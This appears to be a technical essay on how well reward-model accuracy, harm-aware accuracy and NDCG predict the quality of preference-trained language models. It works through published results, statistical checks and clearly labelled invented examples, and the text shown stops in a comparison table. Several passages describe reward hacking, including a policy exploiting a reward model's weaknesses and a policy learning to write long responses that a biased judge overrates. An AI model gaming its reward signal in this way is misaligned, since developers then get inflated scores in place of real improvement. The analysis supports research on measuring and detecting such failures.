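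Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark of reward model accuracy, correlated negatively with the outcome. But Frick and colleagues had picked popular models that scored high on RewardBench, so the result shows only that the benchmark couldn't separate strong reward models from each other.

They also found that a reward model's scores in its worst categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they used scores near the bottom of each model's range. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. This is plausible, but they tested only nine policies and dozens of combinations of metric and domain, so the highest correlations would probably be lower if the experiment were repeated.

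### Where better accuracy stops helping

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark. On most questions, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. They used 17 reward models separately to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They measured the policy's average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before PPO.

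| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three weak models | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Nine decent models | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identifies bad reward models, but above a score of about 50 it doesn't predict which will work better. The correlation between benchmark score and outcome is 0.88 across the first two rows of the table, but −0.26 among the nine decent models alone. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may contribute to the plateau, since a reward model that eventually made the policy worse would still be judged by its best checkpoint.

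In the last row, the reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues had built it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 8B SFT but went through different later training. The gap remained when they weakened the penalty for diverging from the reference model. They therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own, starting from a model in their policy's lineage, rather than download the high-scoring model itself.

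Accuracy is a much better guide for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, than for PPO. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with 16 responses per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-N results. The three reward models in the last row, which did badly in PPO, had the best best-of-N results of the 17. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that accuracy was more closely related to results in best-of-N sampling than in PPO, and that policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could differ considerably.

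This makes sense because best-of-N sampling uses the reward model only to choose from a few responses by an unchanged model. In PPO, the policy changes in response to the rewards and can move towards text that the benchmark never tested. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised rewards mainly by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. It concludes that such weaknesses matter more than RewardBench scores.

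Several recent papers look for a better predictor of policy performance than accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one dataset, verdict accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasoning. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which left little room for a strong correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, also claims to track policy quality more closely than other benchmarks do. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues judge a reward model by how it ranks whole policies, but they tested this on gridworlds and continuous control, not on language models.

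### The size of the gaps

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, even compared with a much less accurate one. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning that the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward.

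Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51. Both rank the responses perfectly, but the second model's training signal is fifty times weaker. Many developers rescale the rewards in each training batch, which would correct this if the gaps were equally small on every prompt, but not if the reward model separated responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

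Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might give widely different rewards to the varied responses of a weak policy but nearly equal rewards to the more uniform responses of a strong one. So no single score for a reward model can predict how well it will train every policy.

This may help explain why accuracy did well in Frick and colleagues' experiment. They used the rewards only to choose pairs for DPO, so the order of the rewards affected training but the size of the gaps between them did not.

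### Why some errors do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what each kind of error does to a policy. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, which raise the probability of responses with above-average reward. In their simplest setting, each response has a score (its logit) that determines its probability, and training changes that score at the rate

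$$\text{push on } y = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Two kinds of harmless error follow from this formula. If a response gets a reward below $V$, training pushes it down, and it makes little difference whether the reward is slightly or far too low. The exception is the best response, which training should be pushing up. And if the policy almost never writes a response, the push on it is tiny whatever its reward.

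An error can even speed up learning. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the policy initially writes the best response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and three bad ones 15% of the time each. The table compares the first update under the true rewards with the first update under a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones.

| Response | True reward | Push | Reward with the error | Push |
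|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gets eight times the push of the best one because the policy generates it ten times as often. Probabilities must add up to one, so the best response becomes less likely at first, despite having the highest reward. The policy then settles on the mediocre response for a long time. With the error, only the best response gets a positive push, and its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that using the true rewards can delay training by an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough to begin with.

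By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. One is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce a bad response because it gets a higher reward than the best one. The other is giving a mediocre reward to a bad response that the policy writes often. The policy can get stuck producing that response even though the reward model still ranks the best response first.

The proof assumes a single prompt, exact updates, and responses that don't influence each other. The last assumption matters most, because in a real language model an update that favours a mediocre response will often favour better responses of the same kind too. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response needn't delay the best one when the two are similar enough.

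They did find a related effect in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting rules at once, one much easier than the other. When the model earned half the reward for satisfying one rule, it learned only the easier rule. When it earned a reward only for satisfying both, it learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

### Harm-aware accuracy

To measure these effects exactly, one would need the true rewards, which are rarely available. Shang and colleagues therefore make one change to ordinary accuracy, which excuses errors that are unlikely to do harm. For pairs, a reward model $r$ gets credit when

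$$r(y_l) < \max\{\,r(y_w),\ \bar V\,\}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\bar V$ is the average reward of ten responses that the starting policy writes to the same prompt. Ordinary accuracy requires $r(y_l) < r(y_w)$. Harm-aware accuracy also gives credit when the rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training is then unlikely to make it more common.

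In this invented example, $\bar V$ is 2.0 for every prompt.

| Reward, preferred | Reward, rejected | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.2 | Correct | Correct |
| 2.9 | 2.4 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | Wrong | Excused |
| 1.8 | 2.6 | Wrong | Wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. In the third pair, training would push both responses down, so their order hardly matters. In the fourth pair, training would push the rejected response up and the preferred one down.

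The rule can leave out harmful errors. If the preferred response in the third pair were the best one possible, its low reward would stop the policy from learning it, yet the metric would still not count the error. A reward model that greatly overrated the policy's own responses could even get 100% on the metric, because every rejected response would score below the policy's average reward.

### How much better it predicts

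Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback. Another reward model, not used in training, stood in for true human preferences. It labelled the pairs used to measure accuracy and scored the trained policies. They also measured each trained policy's win rate against its starting model, with a GPT model as judge.

The following Spearman correlations, calculated from their published results, show how well the two kinds of accuracy predicted each outcome.

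| Starting model | Accuracy and reward gain | Harm-aware accuracy and reward gain | Accuracy and win rate | Harm-aware accuracy and win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Harm-aware accuracy is clearly better for the smaller Llama model and somewhat better at predicting reward gain for the larger one. It makes almost no difference for the other two models. The Qwen model had only been pre-trained, so it probably wrote poor answers at first. If so, nearly every rejected response would have scored above the model's average, leaving almost no errors to excuse. Consistent with this, the model's two accuracies are nearly identical for every reward model.

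With only 13 reward models, each correlation is very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.3 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Shang and colleagues stress that the correlations remain weak and that evaluating reward models reliably is still an open problem.

A developer may care more about choosing a good reward model than about correlations. For both Llama models, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also produced the largest reward gain. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of the best available gain for the larger Llama model and 18% for the smaller one. But for OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. For Qwen, the same reward model scored highest on both metrics, and choosing it would have lost 3%.

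Accuracy can be a poor predictor of win rate. With the larger Llama model, the most accurate of the 13 reward models produced the policy with the lowest win rate, 65%, and the least accurate produced the policy with the highest, 77%. Each win rate comes from one run and 500 prompts, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an accuracy of 83%, near the middle of the group. The smaller Llama policy trained with it won only 0.9% of comparisons with its own starting model, while OLMo trained with the same reward model made the largest reward gain of all 13 runs. Reward hacking is the most likely explanation for the Llama result, but harm-aware accuracy did not predict it. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy was 85%, higher than that of four others whose policies won about 70% of the time or more.

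The choice of prompts for measuring accuracy also matters. When Shang and colleagues calculated both kinds of accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, both measures predicted reward gains much worse, with negative correlations. Accuracy on the training prompts is more relevant, although the table above shows that even this may predict little.

### Compared with NDCG's weights

Some misordered pairs count more than others in both NDCG and harm-aware accuracy. NDCG weights an error by position and labels, whereas harm-aware accuracy depends on what the policy already generates, so the same error can count for one policy and not for another.

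NDCG and harm-aware accuracy both give little weight to errors among poor responses. On the card-trick list, swapping the bottom two responses barely lowers NDCG, and harm-aware accuracy would not count the swap if the policy already wrote better answers than those. The two measures can differ on errors near the top. Suppose a reward model ranked the second-best card-trick response last and got everything else right. This misorders six pairs and lowers NDCG to 0.98. But if the policy wrote answers like the second-best far more often than ones like the best, Shang and colleagues' theory suggests that the mistake could help training reach the best answer sooner.

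NDCG's penalty for swapping the top two responses is also hard to justify from the theory, because it doesn't depend on how well the policy already writes. If both responses are much better than the policy's usual output, learning the wrong one first would still be a large improvement. If the policy already writes at that level, the same swap could stop it from improving further. Neither Frick and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues included NDCG among their metrics, so it is unclear whether it would predict a policy's quality better than accuracy does.

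These arguments concern a reward model's ranking, which guides training. When the policy itself ranks a stored list, as in Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint study, its errors result from training and don't affect what it learns next unless the ranking metric is part of the loss. The theory of harmful and harmless errors therefore doesn't determine how much weight a metric used only for monitoring should give those errors.

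## What a correlation across checkpoints can show

Checkpoints from a single run provide much weaker evidence than the same number of separate models, so Zhou and colleagues' correlations of 0.952 and 0.844 between NDCG and win rate are less convincing than they look.

### Recovering the number of checkpoints

One can check the estimate of eight checkpoints per run against the p-values that Zhou and colleagues print beside their correlations. (The intervals and tests below are not in their paper. They are new calculations from its published figures.)

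The p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the metrics were unrelated and the checkpoints were independent. For eight observations, it has an exact formula:

$$p = 1 - r\left[1+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r^2)+\tfrac{3}{8}(1-r^2)^2\right]$$

With $r = 0.9522$, the bracket is 1.049923 and $p$ is 0.00026, the value Zhou and colleagues report. With seven checkpoints $p$ would have been 0.00093, and with nine, 0.00008. The next table applies the formula to all four correlations with win rate.

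| Correlation with win rate | $r$ | Printed p-value | p-value for eight checkpoints | 95% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG, 0.5B model | 0.9522 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Ranking accuracy, 0.5B model | 0.9493 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| NDCG, 1.8B model | 0.8441 | 0.000840 | 0.0084 | 0.34 to 0.97 |
| Ranking accuracy, 1.8B model | 0.8069 | 0.01548 | 0.0155 | 0.24 to 0.96 |

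Three of the four p-values match to within rounding. The one in the third row has the right digits but is ten times too small, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The corrected p-value is still below the usual 5% threshold, though the result is less striking than it looked.

The intervals come from Fisher's method, which converts $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

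For the larger model's NDCG, $z$ is 1.235. The standard error with eight checkpoints is 0.447, so the 95% interval is 1.235 ± 0.877, or 0.358 to 2.112. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.97. NDCG would explain about 12% of the variation in win rate at the lower end and 94% at the upper end.

### NDCG against ranking accuracy

Zhou and colleagues report slightly higher correlations with win rate for NDCG than for ranking accuracy. Checking whether the intervals overlap is not a valid way to compare these correlations, because both use the same win rates and because NDCG and accuracy are closely correlated. Williams's test accounts for this dependence. Machine translation researchers use it to decide whether one automatic metric agrees with human raters better than another does.

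Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of NDCG and accuracy with win rate, $\bar r$ their average, and $r_{12}$ the correlation between NDCG and accuracy. The test statistic is

$$t = (r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D+\bar r^{\,2}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

with $D = 1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$ and $n-3$ degrees of freedom. With eight checkpoints, $t$ must exceed 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level.

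| | $r_1-r_2$ | $r_{12}$ | $D$ | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | 0.0029 | 0.9938 | 0.0011 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 1.8B model | 0.0372 | 0.9767 | 0.0129 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Neither difference is close to statistically significant. The test has little power with so few checkpoints, so this doesn't show that the two metrics predict equally well. In the larger model's run, accuracy's correlation with win rate would have had to be about 0.75 or lower for NDCG's to be significantly higher.

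### Why even these intervals are too narrow

Both calculations assume that the eight checkpoints are independent observations, but each checkpoint was trained from the weights of the one before. So if NDCG is above its average at one checkpoint, it will probably be above average at the next.

A common approximation for the number of independent observations in such data is $n(1-ab)/(1+ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the correlations between neighbouring values within each of the two series. If both were 0.6, eight checkpoints would be equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones. Fisher's interval for the correlation of 0.952 would then run from −0.37 to nearly 1. The approximation is poor for such short series, so that interval only roughly indicates how much the dependence could matter.

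Yule (1926) illustrated this problem by comparing the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.951, almost exactly the figure for NDCG and win rate in the smaller model's run. Both quantities fell over the period, but there is no reason to think that church weddings caused deaths. Yule called such results nonsense correlations and noted that they would count as certainly significant under the ordinary test.

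A shared trend is enough to produce high correlations across checkpoints. Suppose NDCG and win rate each have a correlation of 0.92 with the number of training steps and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between them would then be 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.85, about what Zhou and colleagues found for the larger model. Almost anything else that changes steadily during training would correlate with win rate about as strongly, including average response length and the distance of the weights from the reference model.

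Nonsense correlations can appear even without a trend. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, examine pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Against that range, 0.952 is still unusual, 0.844 is just outside it and 0.807 is inside it. The range for eight steps may differ somewhat. The comparison is also lenient, because a random walk is as likely to fall as to rise, whereas developers choose training methods that they expect to raise both metrics.

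A developer who saved 200 checkpoints from the same run instead of eight would get a much smaller p-value but hardly any more evidence. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that rank correlations between unrelated walks stay widely spread however long the walks are. Their standard deviation settles at about 0.47 for Spearman's correlation and 0.33 for Kendall's tau. The usual tests assume that this spread shrinks towards zero. With 2,000 observations, they reject independence when Spearman's correlation exceeds 0.044, so they nearly always find a relationship between unrelated walks. Fisher-type tests, permutation tests that shuffle the observations, and the ordinary bootstrap fail for the same reason.

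There are good reasons to expect some connection between NDCG and win rate, and correlations this high show that both metrics mostly rose together in these runs. But the correlations would be much the same whether NDCG tracked win rate closely or both metrics simply responded to more training.

### An invented run

Choosing a checkpoint is harder than noticing that training helps. The following figures are invented, and the win rates are free of sampling error.

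| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| Win rate (%) | 30 | 40 | 47 | 52 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 53 |

The correlation between NDCG and win rate across the eight checkpoints is 0.97, higher than in either of Zhou and colleagues' runs, but over the last three checkpoints it is −0.95. NDCG is highest at checkpoint 8, so a developer who chose by NDCG would get a win rate of 53%, three percentage points lower than at checkpoint 6.

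The correlation across the whole run is high because most of the variation in both metrics comes from the start of the run. The first checkpoint alone accounts for 56% of the covariance. Developers already know that the first checkpoint is worse than the last, so most of the correlation doesn't help them choose between late checkpoints.

Looking only at the early part of the run would also give false confidence. The correlation across the first five checkpoints is 0.9998, but a straight line fitted to them predicts a win rate of 60% at checkpoint 8, which is seven points too high.

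The standard remedy for trends is to correlate the changes from one observation to the next. Ernst and colleagues point out that the steps of two unrelated random walks don't produce nonsense correlations, even though the walks themselves do. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025) notes that the problem also disappears for series that are sufficiently stationary, meaning roughly that they fluctuate around a stable level and the influence of past values fades quickly.

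In the invented run, however, the changes correlate at 0.99 because both metrics improve quickly at first and slowly later, so their changes shrink together. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each metric also leaves a correlation of 0.99, since both curves bend the same way. Ames and Reiter (1961) found a similar problem in 100 economic series drawn at random from a historical collection. The series were often highly correlated, and linear trends alone couldn't explain how strongly each one depended on its own past.

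| Check on the invented run | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation, all eight checkpoints | 0.97 |
| Spearman's rank correlation, all eight | 0.81 |
| Correlation of changes | 0.99 |
| Correlation after removing straight-line trends | 0.99 |
| Correlation, last three checkpoints | −0.95 |
| Changes in the same direction | 5 of 7 |
| Win rate lost by choosing the highest NDCG | 3 points |

A developer would notice the late decline only from the last three rows. The rank correlation, at 0.81, is somewhat lower than the ordinary correlation but would still look like good agreement.

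The number of training steps is a useful baseline. In the invented run, its correlation with win rate is 0.84, even though it contains no information about the quality of the responses. NDCG has a higher correlation, 0.97, but it rises throughout the run, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest NDCG is the same as choosing the last one. A metric that requires extra computation should at least lead to a better choice than always using the last checkpoint.

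### Sampling error in the win rate

Win rate also has random error, because each checkpoint answers a limited number of prompts. If the true win rate is $w$, the standard error with $N$ prompts is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/N}$. Near 50%, this is 2.2 points with 500 prompts, 1.1 with 2,000 and 0.7 with 5,000. The difference between two checkpoints measured on separate sets of 500 prompts has a standard error of 3.2 points. If both answer the same prompts, some of the error cancels. For example, if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points.

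Random error in win rate pulls its correlation with any other metric towards zero. If $V$ is the variance of the true win rates across checkpoints and $e$ is the standard error of each measurement, then roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+e^2}}$$

Over the whole invented run, the win rates vary so much that an error of 2.2 points would lower the correlation only from 0.97 to about 0.95. Over the last three checkpoints, $V$ is 2.3, and the same error would weaken the correlation from −0.95 to about −0.54. The observed correlation would be positive about 18% of the time. So 500 prompts are enough to show that win rate rose during training, but too few to show reliably whether NDCG still tracks it near the peak. With 5,000 prompts, the expected correlation over the last three checkpoints would be about −0.87.

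The formula also helps to judge whether noisy win rates could explain the lower correlation that Zhou and colleagues found for the larger model. They don't give the number of prompts for each checkpoint. But nearly all the reward-model win rates they report for finished models on the dialogue data are multiples of 1/512 to within rounding, which suggests 512 comparisons for each win rate. If the win rate at each checkpoint also came from 512 comparisons, its standard error was at most 2.2 percentage points.

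An error of that size would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.844 only if the true win rates had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across the checkpoints. Over training, the larger model's win rate rose by 52 points against the dataset's chosen responses and by 39 points against the reference model's. A spread that small is therefore unlikely unless nearly all the checkpoints came after most of the improvement. More likely, win rate and NDCG followed differently shaped curves or diverged for part of the run.

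*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge whether a metric is precise enough. It studies how well benchmark results from small models predict which of two large models will be better. It defines a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, with both divided by the average score. Noise could be substantial, as on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, where a one-billion-parameter model's scores spanned 1.7 percentage points over its final 30 checkpoints.

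A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicted its usefulness, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise did so alone. The ratio matters for NDCG because NDCG often varies over a narrow range. In the invented run, it rises by only 0.005 over the last three checkpoints, and whether that rise is meaningful depends on how much NDCG fluctuates randomly between checkpoints.

Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging a model's results over several checkpoints made predictions more reliable. However, they studied pre-training, where scores drift slowly near the end. In preference training, win rate may be past its peak by then. If so, the standard deviation of win rate over the last few checkpoints would include a real decline as well as noise, and averaging across the peak would hide the decline.

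### Comparing separate runs

Developers often have to choose between training methods or settings, as well as between checkpoints of one run. A correlation within each run is little help in choosing between methods or settings, as three more invented runs illustrate. Each cell gives NDCG, then win rate.

| Run | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87, 42% | 0.89, 50% | 0.91, 56% |
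| B | 0.88, 40% | 0.90, 48% | 0.92, 54% |
| C | 0.89, 38% | 0.91, 46% | 0.93, 52% |

Within each run, NDCG and win rate have a correlation of 0.997. But at every step, the run with the highest NDCG has the lowest win rate, and the correlation between runs is −1. Pooling all nine checkpoints gives a correlation of 0.73, which a reader could easily mistake for good evidence that NDCG identifies the better method. A pattern like this could occur if some losses raise NDCG more than others for the same improvement in writing.

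Comparing runs at the same step removes the effect of training time, because every model has had the same number of updates. Separate runs are also much closer to independent observations than checkpoints from one run are. Machine translation researchers usually validate metrics this way, by comparing a metric's scores with human scores across different translation systems.

A simple measure of how well NDCG tracks win rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the run with the higher NDCG also has the higher win rate. In the invented runs, this share is zero. Heineman and colleagues call the corresponding share decision accuracy when they compare rankings of small models with rankings of large ones. It is Kendall's tau on another scale, just as pairwise ranking accuracy is for responses, and it corresponds directly to a developer's choice between runs.

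Chen and colleagues come closer to this kind of comparison than Zhou and colleagues, because they trained nine models with different values of $\gamma$ in separate runs. But they compared the best model from each run, not models at the same training step, and all nine used variants of one loss.

### A better protocol

A study could test whether NDCG is a usable substitute for win rate as follows.

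1. Train with several losses, including DPO and a loss based on NDCG, and use several random seeds for each. If the true correlation between runs were 0.8, about ten independent runs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. If it were 0.5, the study would need about 29. Runs with the same loss are partly redundant, so adding losses is worth more than adding seeds, though a few seeds are necessary to measure how much results vary by chance.

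2. Continue each run until win rate has clearly fallen, even if that takes longer than a developer would normally train. A study that stops at the peak can't show whether NDCG would have warned of the decline. Checkpoints should be closest together around the peak. Storage is the main constraint, because an epoch at the batch size of four that Zhou and colleagues report would involve about 40,000 updates.

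3. Compute both metrics on prompts that the model hasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues measured win rate on responses to training prompts, which is informative about how DPO behaves but less so about how users would find the model. The lists, the score that orders them, the sampling temperature and the comparison responses should stay the same throughout.

4. Plot NDCG and win rate against the training step for each run. Then calculate the correlation of their changes, the correlation within late windows and the share of changes in the same direction. The study should fix the windows before looking at the results, for example as the last third of each run, since it is easy to find a short window with almost any correlation. A window of three checkpoints is enough for an illustration but not for a study.

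5. At each step, correlate NDCG with win rate across runs and count how many pairs of runs the two metrics order the same way. The same calculation for ranking accuracy, the training loss and KL divergence would show whether NDCG predicts better than other measures that need no judge. For confidence intervals, resample whole runs, not individual checkpoints, so that the dependence within each run stays intact.

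6. Use the same prompts at every checkpoint, and at least 2,000 of them near the peak. Twelve runs with ten checkpoints each would then need up to 240,000 responses, which is feasible for models as small as the ones in the existing studies. Repeating the generation with new random samples at a few checkpoints would show how much of the variation is noise.

7. For each run, report the win rate lost by choosing the checkpoint with the highest NDCG, and compare it with the loss from always choosing the last checkpoint. This requires two sets of prompts, one to find the checkpoint with the best win rate and another to measure the difference. With a single set, the best checkpoint's win rate would be too high, because random error helps to decide which one looks best. If eight checkpoints all had a true win rate of 55% and each answered 500 different prompts, the best would appear to be about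 3.2 points above the average. NDCG would then seem to cost three points in a run where the choice of checkpoint made no difference at all.

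## Whether the judge is independent of the training labels

A study with many runs and precise win rates could still mislead if the judge's errors match those in the training labels. In Zhou and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the same reward model seems to have produced both the training labels and the win-rate judgments.

### One reward model for both jobs

Zhou and colleagues labelled their lists with a DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which had itself learned from the helpful-and-harmless dialogues. If it gives response $j$ on a list of $K$ the score $r_j$, the response's label is

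$$s_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\sigma(r_j - r_l)$$

For win rate, they describe the judge only as "a trained reward model, such as DeBERTa", and they name no other.

NDCG then measures how well the policy's ordering of stored responses agrees with DeBERTa's scores, and win rate measures how DeBERTa scores the policy's new responses. Each score reflects partly what people would value and partly the reward model's error. If the error is similar for similar kinds of text, a policy can learn it from the lists and reproduce it in new responses, which raises both metrics.

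In this invented example, the reward model overrates long responses.

| Response | Value to people | Bonus for length | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and good | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Long and fair | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| Short and poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

An early checkpoint ranks the three responses as people would and writes responses like the short, good one. Its NDCG is 0.92 and its pairwise accuracy is 67%. A later checkpoint ranks the long response first and writes responses like it. Its NDCG and accuracy are perfect, and the reward model always scores its text above the earlier checkpoint's. But under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the later checkpoint's text 38% of the time.

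Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used a reward model in place of human evaluation to build the lists, and that "subtle discrepancies" between the two may remain. They don't apply this caution to win rate, which the same discrepancies could inflate.

### GPT-4's verdicts on the same models

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each finished model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives win rates in percent for some of their models. The Plackett-Luce loss extends DPO to whole rankings, and LiPO weights each pair by the positions of its two responses in the ranking.

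| Training | Reward model, 0.5B | GPT-4, 0.5B | Reward model, 1.8B | GPT-4, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 29.5 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| DPO | 35.0 | 28.3 | 57.6 | 47.6 |
| DPO, Plackett-Luce loss | 46.9 | 35.7 | 63.7 | 55.1 |
| LiPO | 53.7 | 35.6 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| NDCG-based loss | 58.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 69.1 |

For the smaller model, replacing the Plackett-Luce loss with LiPO raises reward-model win rate by seven points but leaves GPT-4 win rate unchanged. This could be because the policy only learned more of the reward model's errors, but the evidence is weak because the two GPT-4 figures have reported margins of four to seven points either way, which could easily hide a real improvement. For the larger model, both judges favour LiPO, by ten and eight points.

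The full results cover twelve models of each size, the reference model and eleven trained ones. The two judges' win rates correlate at 0.94 across the 0.5B models and 0.96 across the 1.8B models. The judges put 55 of the 66 pairs of 0.5B models in the same order, and 62 of the 66 pairs of 1.8B models. So the reward model is a good guide to which of two very different training methods GPT-4 would favour, and most of the gains are unlikely to come from errors peculiar to DeBERTa.

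This agreement gives some support to the checkpoint correlations between NDCG and reward-model win rate (0.952 for the smaller model and 0.844 for the larger). If the judges agreed as closely across checkpoints as they do across methods, the correlation between NDCG and GPT-4 win rate would have to be at least 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.65 for the larger. But the judges may agree less closely across checkpoints, because late checkpoints of one run differ much less than the eleven training methods do.

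Win rate improves more when the reward model is the judge than when GPT-4 is. For each extra point of reward-model win rate, GPT-4 win rate rises by about two-thirds of a point at both model sizes. A developer who reported only the reward-model win rate would probably exaggerate the improvement.

The judges can disagree when models are similar. Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model with four versions of their loss that differed only in the discount function.

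| Discount at rank $r$ | GPT-4 win rate | Reward-model win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1/r$ | 43.4 | 56.6 |
| $1/\log(1+r)$ | 42.8 | 58.4 |
| $1/\sqrt{r}$ | 40.5 | 59.2 |
| $1/r^2$ | 40.4 | 59.4 |

The two judges rank the four versions in exactly opposite orders. The differences are small enough to be noise, but many choices developers make late in a project also depend on differences this small.

The judges also differ on model size. GPT-4 gives the larger reference model a much higher win rate than the smaller one (37% against 20%), while the reward model gives them almost the same win rate. Larger models may make fewer factual mistakes, which a small reward model could easily fail to detect. The discrepancy means that the reward model can miss a substantial difference in quality, but it doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints of one model.

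### Labels from one model and verdicts from several

Zhao and colleagues took more care over this problem. They labelled their lists with ArmoRM, then the leading open reward model on RewardBench, and worried that their policies might overfit to it. So they measured win rate against the reference model not only with ArmoRM but also with a second reward model that compares two responses directly, and with GPT-4 Turbo on two public benchmarks.

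The second reward model is not fully independent of ArmoRM. Both come from a group called RLHFlow and build on Llama 3 8B, so they may share some errors, which makes GPT-4 Turbo a better check.

The next table compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: DPO on every pair in the list, and OPO, Zhao and colleagues' method based on NDCG.

| Judge | Prompts | DPO on all pairs | OPO |
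|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, which made the labels | 1,968 | 83.31 | 83.05 |
| Pair-preference reward model | 1,968 | 85.34 | 84.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 805 | 82.79 | 87.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MT-Bench | 80 | 61.56 | 67.81 |

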